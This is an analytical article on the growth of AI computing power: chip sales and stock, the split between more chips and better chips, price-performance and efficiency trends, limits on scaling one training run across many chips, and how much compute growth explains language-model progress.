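The size of the largest single site has so far grown at close to the pace of the world's supply of AI chips, so its share of the stock has stayed fairly constant. Colossus had about 2% of the stock when it opened in September 2024, and Prometheus had a little over 2% in May 2026. Colossus 2, at 1.1 million, would have had about 3%. An individual developer can grow faster for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year in 2024 and 2025.

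### The slowdown in new supply

The growth rate of the stock of AI chips has been falling towards that of sales, as it must once a surge in sales ends. Sales surged in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went into mass production just after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales have since grown about 2.5× a year. Its earlier estimate of 3.3× (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) includes the surge.

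The quarterly figures show the same surge. Capacity sold rose 5.9× between the last quarters of 2022 and 2023, and 3.6× over the following year. Much of the difference between 3.6× and 2.5× again comes from the three designers that first appear in the data in 2024. Without them, the growth is 2.9×.

Epoch AI argues that the missing designers matter little to its 3.3× trend because they made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its revised figures, they account for 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of that year. More than half of this is Amazon's, partly because Epoch AI spread Amazon's sales evenly over 2024 even though Trainium2 only became available late in the year. The effect on the long trend is still small. From the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, growth is 3.7× a year with the three designers and 3.5× without them.

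In an older series, Epoch AI found that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3× a year since 2019. The slowdown to 2.5× therefore looks like a return to normal after an exceptional year.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

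### How much of the supply growth is more chips?

Epoch AI publishes both the number of chips and their capacity for each quarter, so it is possible to separate the two. For Nvidia, the series covers the whole period from the A100 to Blackwell. These are the third quarters of each year, with the versions for the Chinese market included:

| Third quarter | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
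|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 | 0.86 |
| 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 | 0.78 |
| 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | 2.30 |
| Growth | 4.7× | 32× | 6.9× |

Over the three years, the number of chips grew 1.7× a year and the average chip improved 1.9× a year. On a log scale, more chips account for 44% of the growth in capacity and better chips for 56%.

The share of growth that came from more chips varied widely from year to year. Between 2022 and 2023, as Nvidia moved from the A100 to the H100, more chips accounted for 39% of the growth. The next year they accounted for more than 100%, because Nvidia sold many more H100s but also sold the H20, a chip for China with only 15% of the H100's speed, which lowered the average speed per chip. After Blackwell replaced the H100, Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier,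 but their total capacity was 2.9 times as high.

The three-year period starts just before one change of chip generation and ends just after another, which raises the share of growth from better chips. If the period starts in 2023 instead, the share from more chips rises from 44% to 49%. Epoch AI's model also seems to miss some Blackwells. If Nvidia sold 18% more of them than estimated, as Huang's total implies, the three-year share from more chips rises only to 46%.

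The definition of a chip matters much more. If each die counts as a chip, so that a Blackwell package counts as two, Nvidia's sales grew 8.7× over the three years instead of 4.7×, and the increase in the number of dies accounts for 62% of the growth in capacity.

Google's TPUs show that a single quarter can be misleading. Shipping more chips accounted for about 72% of the growth in the TPU capacity Broadcom shipped from the second to the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter, with a total capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. That is 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, up from about 2.1 in the second quarter. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of a newer model, the TPU 8i, during its third fiscal quarter, which probably explains part of the increase in capacity per chip.

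A year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, Google had received about 780,000 TPUs with a total capacity of 800,000 H100-equivalents. Over the year, the number of chips barely changed while capacity grew 2.5×, so almost all of the growth came from better chips. The two estimates were made ten months apart and Epoch AI may have revised the older one, but no likely revision would bring the share of growth from more chips close to 72%. Google bought large numbers of the cheap v6e before switching to the TPUv7, which has about 2.5 times the capacity and costs about three times as much.

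Across all five designers, the number of chips sold per quarter rose only 20% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, while the total capacity of those chips rose 2.9×. More chips account for 17% of that growth. The cumulative number of chips sold grew faster, from about 9 million by September 2024 to 19 million a year later, because even flat sales keep adding to the total. More chips account for 62% of the growth in cumulative capacity.

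Each share is correct for its own purpose. A developer who fills a new data centre with the latest chips benefits mostly from better chips, while one who keeps old clusters running and adds new ones also benefits from having more chips. That year was also unusual because Nvidia and Google were both replacing cheaper chips with much larger ones.

In all these splits, a better chip means one with a higher peak speed at 8 bits. For running AI agents, which reread very long contexts, memory and the links between chips matter more. On Epoch AI's index for this kind of work, the capacity of the world's chips grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6× by peak speed. The number of chips is the same on either measure, so the whole difference counts as better chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that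 one GB300, the server version of the B300, rates eight times as high as an H200 on the index. However, the index describes potential performance, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

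## Could so many chips have been bought if each had not improved?

Developers could probably have bought as many chips without the improvements, and perhaps more, because older chips are cheaper. But those chips would have supplied less computing power for the money. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $3.5 billion. For that sum, a developer could have bought between 240,000 and 480,000 V100s, with 31% to 61% of the computing power. This assumes that investors would still have put up the money, which people disagree about.

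Log shares can't settle the matter, because they only divide up past growth. They also change if we count dollars instead of chips.

### Counting dollars instead of chips

A cluster's speed is the number of chips times the performance of each. It is also

cluster FLOP/s = spending × price-performance

where price-performance is the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. To get from the first identity to the second, multiply the number of chips by the price of a chip, and divide the performance of a chip by the same price. If chips always cost the same, both identities would give the same shares. Since newer chips cost more, part of what looked like growth from better chips becomes growth in spending.

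In the leading clusters that Pilz and colleagues studied, performance grew 2.5× a year and hardware cost grew 1.9×, so price-performance grew about 1.32×. Higher spending therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance (ln 1.9 / ln 2.5), although the larger number of chips accounts for only half.

| What grew | Share from more chips | Share from more spending |
|---|---|---|
| Leading clusters, 2019 to 2025 | 50% | 70% |
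| Training compute, AlexNet to Llama 3.1 | 49% | 73% |
| AI chip capacity sold, third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 17% | about 40% |

The second row uses a price of $499 for each of AlexNet's two gaming cards and $34,000 for an H100. Without adjusting for inflation, speed per dollar rose only about ninefold, which accounts for 12% of the growth in compute, compared with 35% for faster chips. The comparison slightly understates the improvement, because gaming cards sell for much less than data-centre chips.

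Epoch AI estimates that since 2020, the compute used to train language models has grown 5× a year and the cost of training them 3.5× a year. On a log scale, higher spending therefore accounts for 78% of the growth in compute. This includes spending on longer runs as well as on more chips and more expensive ones, since a run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much.

### Performance per dollar

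According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is growth of 1.32× a year. Growth was faster in its headline example, which compares the H100 with the P100. The H100 cost six times as much at release as the P100 had six years earlier, but it is about 47 times as fast at 16 bits, so it performs roughly eight times as much computation per dollar. Epoch AI puts the gain at seventeen times, but getting near that figure requires comparing the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed.

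Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66). For this estimate Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. Adding up its quarterly spending figures shows how uneven the growth was:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Log share of spending |
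|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 85% |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 43% |

Over the two years together, spending accounts for 65% of the growth in capacity sold.

Price-performance depends on profit margins as well as technology. Between early 2023 and late 2025 the H100 line became 25% better value in Epoch AI's data without getting any faster, because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation accounted for the rest of the gain. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's newer GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its supplier and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia, which earns a high margin. When demand pushes up Nvidia's prices, spending rises and price-performance falls, even if buyers get the same number of the same chips.

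These prices leave out servers and networking, which roughly double the total cost in Pilz and colleagues' formula. Leaving them out has little effect on growth rates as long as their share of the total stays the same.

### Performance per watt

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch AI's later overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year.

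The slower rate may be the better guide to recent chips. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the costs of storing and regenerating AI content, calculates that a trillion 16-bit operations take 14.1 joules on Nvidia's P100 of 2016, 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 of 2024. Efficiency rose elevenfold in the first four years, when Nvidia introduced matrix units, and 2.9-fold in the next four, or about 1.31× a year. Pilz and colleagues report a similar rate for whole clusters, 1.34× a year, and attribute nearly all of it to the chips, because cooling and power conversion were already fairly efficient.

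Efficiency has improved somewhat faster at the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity in one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. This implies that computing capacity per unit of power has grown by a factor of 1.43 a year.

Performance per watt and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on AI chips still buys hardware that draws about as many watts as before. A developer that doubles its chip budget roughly doubles its electricity demand.

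### Building a 2024 cluster from 2017 chips

Suppose Nvidia had never improved on the V100, and a developer wanted the 16-bit computing power of 100,000 H100s. It would need

100,000 × 989 / 125 ≈ 790,000 V100s

Summit, which also ran on V100s, gives a basis for the other costs. It cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars and needed 13 megawatts. The imagined cluster would be 28.6 times as fast, so its hardware would cost about $5.7 billion and need 370 megawatts. Half of xAI's Colossus has the computing power of 100,000 H100s and serves as the comparison:

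| | H100s | V100s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 790,000 | 7.9× |
| Silicon in the chips | 81 m² | 645 m² | 7.9× |
| Hardware cost | $3.5 billion | $5.7 to $11 billion | 1.6× to 3.3× |
| Power | 150 MW | 370 to 690 MW | 2.5× to 4.6× |

The upper cost of $11 billion allows for Summit's discount. Summit's builders reportedly paid close to half the normal price for their GPUs, so the upper figure assumes a company would pay double for everything in the cluster. This overcorrects, since the discount applied only to the chips. All these costs are rough. Pilz and colleagues expect their estimates to be within a factor of three of the true value in 90% of cases.

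The upper power figure is based on how much power each chip draws. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the V100 at 0.357 trillion operations per second per watt, which works out to 350 watts per chip. Epoch AI finds that GPUs use about 40% of the power in AI data centres, and including the rest brings the total to 690 megawatts.

The benefit of better chips depends on what was scarce. If chips had not improved, a developer with a fixed budget would have had 31% to 61% of the computing power it actually had. With a fixed supply of silicon, it would have had only 13%, because the older and newer chips are almost exactly the same size. When silicon is scarce, speed per chip therefore matters more than price-performance would suggest.

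The comparison also depends on which older chip is used. The V100 already offered a lot of computing power for its price because it had matrix units. With P100s, the same computing power would take about 4.7 million chips costing $27 billion, compared with $3.4 billion for the H100s at their release price. The P100s alone would draw 1.4 gigawatts, twenty times as much as the H100s. It is hard to imagine anyone building such a system in 2024, even if so many chips could work together.

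### How budgets respond to cheaper computation

A fixed budget is itself an assumption. Cheaper computation may persuade developers to spend more, because projects that used to be too expensive become worthwhile, or less, because they can get what they need for less money. Economists describe the response with an elasticity. If P is price-performance and everything else stays the same, then

computing power bought ∝ P^ε

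spending ∝ P^(ε − 1)

Cheaper computation leaves budgets unchanged if ε = 1. If ε is above 1, it raises spending, so part of the growth attributed to spending in the second identity is an effect of better chips.

For the leading clusters, where price-performance grew 1.32× a year and performance 2.5×, the results look like this:

| ε | Growth caused by cheaper computation | Share of all growth |
|---|---|---|
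| 0.5 | 1.15× a year | 15% |
| 1 | 1.32× a year | 30% |
| 2 | 1.74× a year | 61% |
| 3.3 | 2.5× a year | 100% |

Every row uses the same data on clusters. Nobody seems to have measured ε for AI computing, so the causal share of better chips could be well above or below its log share. But an elasticity of 3.3 would be very high, so cheaper chips probably did not cause all of the growth.

### Which came first, the money or the cheap computation?

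Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending and a smaller part to better hardware. Pilz and colleagues likewise name a surge in AI investment as the main cause of growth in clusters. They note that the performance of the fastest machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers grew only 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023, when most of the money came from slowly growing government budgets. But the list measures 64-bit arithmetic, so it misses most of the improvements chip designers made for AI.

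A fairer comparison is between companies and public institutions, which could buy the same generations of AI chips. The companies' leading clusters grew 2.7× a year and the public ones 1.9×, and different chips can't explain much of that gap. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the price of Colossus.

The timing of the recent boom also suggests that bigger budgets, more than better chips, drove purchases. From the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2024, quarterly spending on AI chips rose sevenfold, from $3.8 billion to $27 billion, while performance per dollar barely improved. When Blackwell then made computation much cheaper, spending grew more slowly. Individual developers' spending has also grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending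 on compute grew 4× a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's grew 3× a year. For price-performance growth of 1.49× a year to account for all of Anthropic's growth, ε would have to be about 4.5.

The opposing argument is that better chips helped attract the money that bought more of them. Rahman writes in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that better chips lowered the cost of computation and "enabled large-scale AI training". Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which systems such as GPT-3 drew investment, which paid for larger clusters and better systems, which drew more investment. The cycle could start only if someone could afford to produce an impressive result before the large investments arrived.

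At 30% utilisation, about 6,800 V100s could have trained GPT-3 in two weeks. Training it as quickly on AlexNet's graphics cards would have taken more than 500,000 of them, nineteen times the number of chips in Summit, and the cards alone would have cost about $260 million. It seems doubtful that OpenAI could have raised that much for an unproven idea in 2020.

Both arguments can be right about different periods. Until about 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of hardware, so cheaper computation could account for nearly all of the growth without larger budgets. Cheaper computation also let three university researchers train AlexNet. Since about 2010, and especially since 2023, spending has grown too fast for cheaper chips to be the main direct cause.

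Spending can also increase the supply of chips without any progress in density. Manufacturers can build more factories if buyers will pay enough, and production costs often fall as manufacturers gain experience. Nvidia's chip sales grew 1.7× a year from 2022 to 2025, while the density of its chips grew about 1.2× a year. But factories take time to expand, and some of the extra supply came at the expense of other buyers. In 2025, demand for AI chips drove up memory prices for phones, cars and games consoles. Spending on chips also funds chip design, so some of the improvement in price-performance results from spending.

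### Evidence from China

Comparing similar developers with similar budgets but different chips would help separate these explanations. US export controls have created an imperfect version of this experiment.

In 2024 buyers spent about $12 billion on the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, although it offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Demand didn't collapse when computation became about three times as expensive, which fits the view that money matters more than chip improvement. But the H20's fast memory makes it better at running models than its peak speed suggests, and nobody knows how much the same buyers would have spent on H100s.

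Other evidence suggests that weak chips are a poor substitute for good ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Buyers would hardly take that risk if they could install more of the permitted chips instead. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses the company's own chips, has about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI. Colossus had roughly as much in September 2024. But the export controls also restrict chipmaking equipment, which limits how many chips Huawei can get. Chinese AI companies also have less money. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

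Developers' budgets before and after each new generation of chips would be better evidence, especially if developers also gave their reasons for each increase. If budgets rise when computation gets cheaper, even in years without a jump in revenue or a striking new model, ε is probably above 1. If they follow revenue regardless of chip prices, the money explanation is stronger. A long stall in price-performance would be a stricter test. The stall in 2023 and early 2024 lasted little more than a year and came during a shortage, when buyers were taking almost any chip they could get.

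## How many chips can work on one training run?

Roughly six million H100s could probably work on one three-month training run before communication between chips slowed it down much. Meta used 16,384 to train Llama 3.1 405B. The six million estimate comes from a theoretical model and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, mostly because researchers don't know how large a batch of data a very large model can use.

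A faster chip speeds up everything it calculates, but an added chip helps only with work that can be done in parallel. If 1% of a job can't be divided among chips, 100 chips finish the job about 50 times as fast as one chip, and even a million finish it slightly less than 100 times as fast. Replacing a single chip with one twice as fast would halve the time for both the divisible and indivisible parts.

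### Four ways to divide the work

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to split a training run:

| Method | What it divides | What the chips send | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch of examples | Gradients | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | The weights within each layer | Partial results | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
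| Pipeline parallelism | The layers of the model | The output of one group of layers | Whenever data passes to the next group |
| Expert parallelism | Alternative sub-networks ("experts") within a layer | Tokens' data, to the experts and back | In every layer with experts |

The last method works only for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to one or a few of the experts in a layer.

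Developers combine these methods because communication overhead grows with the number of parts in each split, while the number of chips is the product of all the splits. Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, was trained on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips, with the data split 64 ways, the layers 8 ways, and the weights within each layer 8 ways. Only 64 copies of the model had to exchange gradients, rather than the 4,096 that splitting the data alone would have required.

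### One step of training Llama 3.1 405B

The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta divided the model and the data for most of the training:

8 (tensor) × 16 (pipeline) × 128 (data) = 16,384 chips

Each copy of the model ran across 16 servers with eight chips each. Each training step processed about 16.8 million tokens in 2,048 sequences, or 16 sequences for each of the 128 copies.

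The first server in a copy runs a sequence through roughly the first eight of the model's 126 layers. Each of its chips handles an eighth of every weight matrix, and the chips combine their results as they go. The server then passes its output to the second server and starts on the next sequence. After the sixteenth server finishes its layers, the gradients travel back through the servers in reverse order. Once all the sequences are done, the 128 copies add up their gradients and update the weights.

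At 400 trillion operations per second per chip, a step takes

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 16.8 × 10⁶ / (16,384 × 400 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.2 seconds

The whole run took about 1.1 million steps, including earlier ones with smaller batches.

Each chip holds about 3.2 billion weights. With data parallelism, it receives about 19 gigabytes per step, made up of gradients, which Meta added up at 32 bits, and updated weights at 16 bits. This takes at least 0.4 seconds over the network between servers, which carries 50 gigabytes per second, but the chips can do most of it while they calculate. Tensor parallelism requires at least 120 gigabytes per chip per step, which would take at least 2.4 seconds over the same network. The chips would often have to wait, because the next calculation needs the result. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside each server, where Nvidia's much faster NVLink connects the chips, and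 used data parallelism over the longest routes, where the network had only a seventh of the full capacity.

Pipelines waste time in a different way. The last server has nothing to do until the first sequence reaches it, and the first server has to wait for the gradients to come back. With p stages and m pieces of data, the chips are idle for a fraction

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

of the time. Sending 16 sequences one by one through 16 stages would leave them idle 48% of the time. Meta reduced the waste by giving each server several separate groups of layers, so that the data went round the servers more than once. If each server had eight such groups, the idle time would fall to about 10%.

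The pipeline also helps explain the drop in utilisation when Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, since each copy of the model then had 16 sequences instead of 32 to keep its pipeline full. Speed per chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second, so twice as many chips did 1.86 times as much work.

### The critical batch size

A larger batch would have given the extra chips more to do. But a gradient is an average over examples, and once it is precise enough, further examples barely improve it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

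progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At a tenth of the critical batch size, doubling the batch gives 1.83 times as much progress per step, which is nearly ideal. At the critical size it gives 1.33 times as much, and at ten times the critical size it gives only 1.05 times as much. A run at the critical size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data.

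Fortunately for developers, the critical batch size grows as models train on more data. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that it follows a power law in the number of training tokens, and cites an earlier fit in which it is proportional to

(training tokens)^0.47

For Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens, published versions of that fit give roughly 30 million tokens, about twice Meta's largest batch. This is a long extrapolation, because the fit in *Power Lines* comes from a model with 302 million weights. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites evidence that the growth comes mostly from more data, not larger models.

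The critical batch size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it on two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. When the researchers started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew, the smaller model reached a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps. Meta also increased the batch size while training Llama 3.1, from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million.

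Batch size still grows more slowly than dataset size. If a developer uses 100 times as much data, the power law allows a batch about 9 times as large, so the run needs about 11 times as many consecutive steps.

### How large a run could get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how far developers could scale up a three-month run before these limits started to matter. Their program represents a language model as a stack of layers that only multiply matrices, which is most of the work in a real model. It assumes 20 training tokens per weight, following the "Chinchilla" rule from DeepMind researchers, and a batch that grows with the sixth root of training compute. It then tries every way of dividing the work among a given number of chips and picks the fastest. It also assumes that chips never fail and that all experts are equally busy, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

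They say that utilisation has started to fall when it drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain:

| Hardware | Training compute at which utilisation starts to fall |
|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 with delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 with NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 with both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

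These figures are for models without experts. With experts, the H100's threshold is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 40 times as much compute as Grok 4's. If H100s ran as fast as they did in training Llama 3.1, finishing the run in three months would take about 6.3 million of them, or nearly a fifth of the world's stock in mid-2026.

The H100 has a lower threshold than the A100 even though it is about three times as fast. Its memory and network links improved less than its arithmetic speed, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. The same delay in moving data wastes more computation on a faster chip.

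Developers can go past these thresholds if they accept lower utilisation. However, there is also a size that they can't exceed in three months with any number of chips. A model with N weights needs 20N / B steps for a batch of B tokens, and in each step the data must pass through every layer twice, forwards and backwards, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way. If each multiplication and the communication after it take at least t seconds, then

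(20N / B) × 4 × layers × t ≤ training time

With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so at most 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that many steps are enough to train a model with just under 400 trillion weights, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Llama 3.1's steps were more than a thousand times as long as this minimum, so the delay hardly affected them.

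The largest possible run is proportional to (B / (layers × t))². Halving the delay t would therefore allow a run four times as large, but errors in the inputs are also squared. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimates could be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

The threshold depends most on how fast the batch size can grow. Zhang and colleagues published the 0.47 power law just before the paper came out. When Epoch AI put it into the model, the H100's threshold rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even faster growth rate, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, raises it to 3 × 10³³, but many of DeepSeek's models trained on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Power Lines* broadly supports Zhang and colleagues' law, so the original threshold looks too low. A run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would take nearly a billion H100s, so developers would run out of chips and money long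 before reaching that threshold.

### Newer links between chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider H100s in groups of eight, with slower links between groups than within them. Newer systems have larger groups. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists 72 chips for Nvidia's GB200 rack, 384 for Huawei's CloudMatrix and 8,960 for a pod of Google's TPU v5p.

In theory, faster links allow much larger training runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also considered H100s in a SuperPOD, a larger Nvidia system in which the links between servers are 4.5 times as fast. With those links, bandwidth doesn't limit training until 10³⁴ FLOP, and delays become the tighter limit, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The calculation assumes that the fast links reach every chip in the cluster, but a real H100 SuperPOD has only 256 chips.

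Google has come closest to linking thousands of chips this way. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that its pods grew from 256 chips with TPU v2 in 2017 to 9,216 with Ironwood in 2025. Over the same period, each chip became 50 times as fast at 16 bits, so a pod's total speed rose about 1,800-fold. On a log scale, 48% of that growth came from more chips. The combined speed of each chip's links rose only 2.4-fold, so an Ironwood chip has to do about 21 times as much arithmetic per byte exchanged as a TPU v2 chip to avoid being slowed by its links.

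### Failures

When every chip has to finish its part of a step before the next can begin, one broken chip stops all the others. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned for things like software updates. The other 419 occurred roughly once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148, faults in their main memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Slow chips were harder to find than broken ones, because a single slow chip can hold up thousands of others without reporting an error.

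Meta's rate works out to about one interruption per chip every six years. A run on a million equally reliable chips would be interrupted every three minutes, so recovery would have to take much less time than that.

Google has made recovery from hardware failures much faster. According to *Gemini* (2023), keeping spare copies of the model in memory raised the share of time spent on useful training from 85% to 97% in the company's largest run. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports several hardware failures an hour while training a later model. The system dropped the affected group of chips and continued training on the rest, which delayed the run by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing.

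*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, simulates much larger clusters in which each chip fails once a year. It gives the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful work:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group that stops for every failure | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group that continues without the failed chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
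| Sixteen separate groups | 99% | 96% | 86% |

The simulation in the second row also gives a useful share of 58% for 1.2 million chips, so doubling the number to 2.4 million adds only 38% to the useful work. But the simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year, which is pessimistic. At Meta's failure rate, 2.4 million chips would fail about as often as 400,000 chips do in the simulation, and the useful share would be between 69% and 80%.

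The sixteen groups do better because they don't wait for each other. Each trains its own copy of the model and exchanges parts of it with a central program in the background. Once enough groups have sent updates, the program combines what it has received, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. The copies diverge between exchanges, so this isn't mathematically the same as conventional training. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

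### Training at several sites

Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPU pods in several data centres in 2023 and did the same for Gemini 2.5. According to the notes in *multicluster training*, each pod held a copy of the model, so only data-parallel communication had to cross between pods. OpenAI also used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, the model's chief system architect, said in remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5* that this was because no single cluster had enough computing power.

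Splitting a training run between distant sites can slow it only slightly. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 GPUs, first at one site in Chicago and then split between Chicago and a site in Virginia about 1,000 kilometres away. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds. Utilisation fell from 51% to 49%. Each site added up its own gradients before sending them, and the chips kept calculating during the exchange. The test was a demonstration of Nvidia's own software. The slowdown would probably be greater with many more chips per site, because each step would be shorter but the gradients would be just as large.

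Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a much larger hypothetical run, with 3.7 million GPUs at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens for 100 days. Extrapolating from *Power Lines* gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. At 6 million gigabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, exchanging the gradients takes 0.22 seconds, or less than 5% of a step. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres, excluding chips.

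That run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's basic threshold for the H100. The two results don't conflict, because Epoch AI assumes that coordinating the chips within each site is already a solved problem. Long distances between sites are manageable because data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, whereas communication within each copy of the model happens thousands of times as often.

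The public internet is far too slow for this. A 10-gigabit connection could transmit gradients for only about 560 million weights per second.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into producing the model's attempts at tasks. Epoch AI considers this work easier to divide among chips than pre-training. Each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can work on a separate problem, and the groups don't need to exchange data until they finish. AlphaGo Zero's simulated games were just as easy to divide.

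The groups also have little to send. The text of a 10,000-token attempt is about 40 kilobytes, while a full set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B is 1.6 terabytes at 32 bits. If a group fails, the developer loses a few attempts and the rest of the run continues. The groups do need new weights after each model update, but the weights can arrive late if the developer is willing to train on attempts by a slightly older version.

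More chips can produce more attempts, but they can't make each one much faster, because a model writes an attempt one token at a time and every token depends on those before it. Once a copy of the model has enough chips to run well, a developer who wants long attempts to finish sooner needs faster chips, memory and links.

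## How much of the gain in AI capability does compute growth explain?

Growth in training compute explains roughly 30% to 70% of the progress in language models, if current estimates of how fast algorithms and data improve are right. On those estimates, more chips account for about 12% to 28% of the progress and denser transistors for 5% to 12%. The ranges are wide because estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten. Some of the most important algorithms also deliver their full benefit only in very large training runs, so their effect is hard to separate from that of compute.

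### What ten times the compute buys

While a language model trains, developers track its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and the published figure is an average over many tokens. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, build on a formula for this loss that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

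L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer has to divide a given amount of compute C between a larger model and more data. With the best division, the formula becomes

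L = E + K / C^γ, where γ = αβ / (α + β)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a γ of 0.093 from its own small experiments and 0.154 from DeepMind's. At those values, ten times the compute shrinks the part of the loss above E by 19% to 30%. If E is 1.9, as in the paper's experiments, ten times the compute would lower a loss of 2.4 to between 2.25 and 2.30, and raise the typical probability of the correct token from 9.1% to at most 10.5%. Halving the gap to E would take between 90 and 1,700 times the compute.

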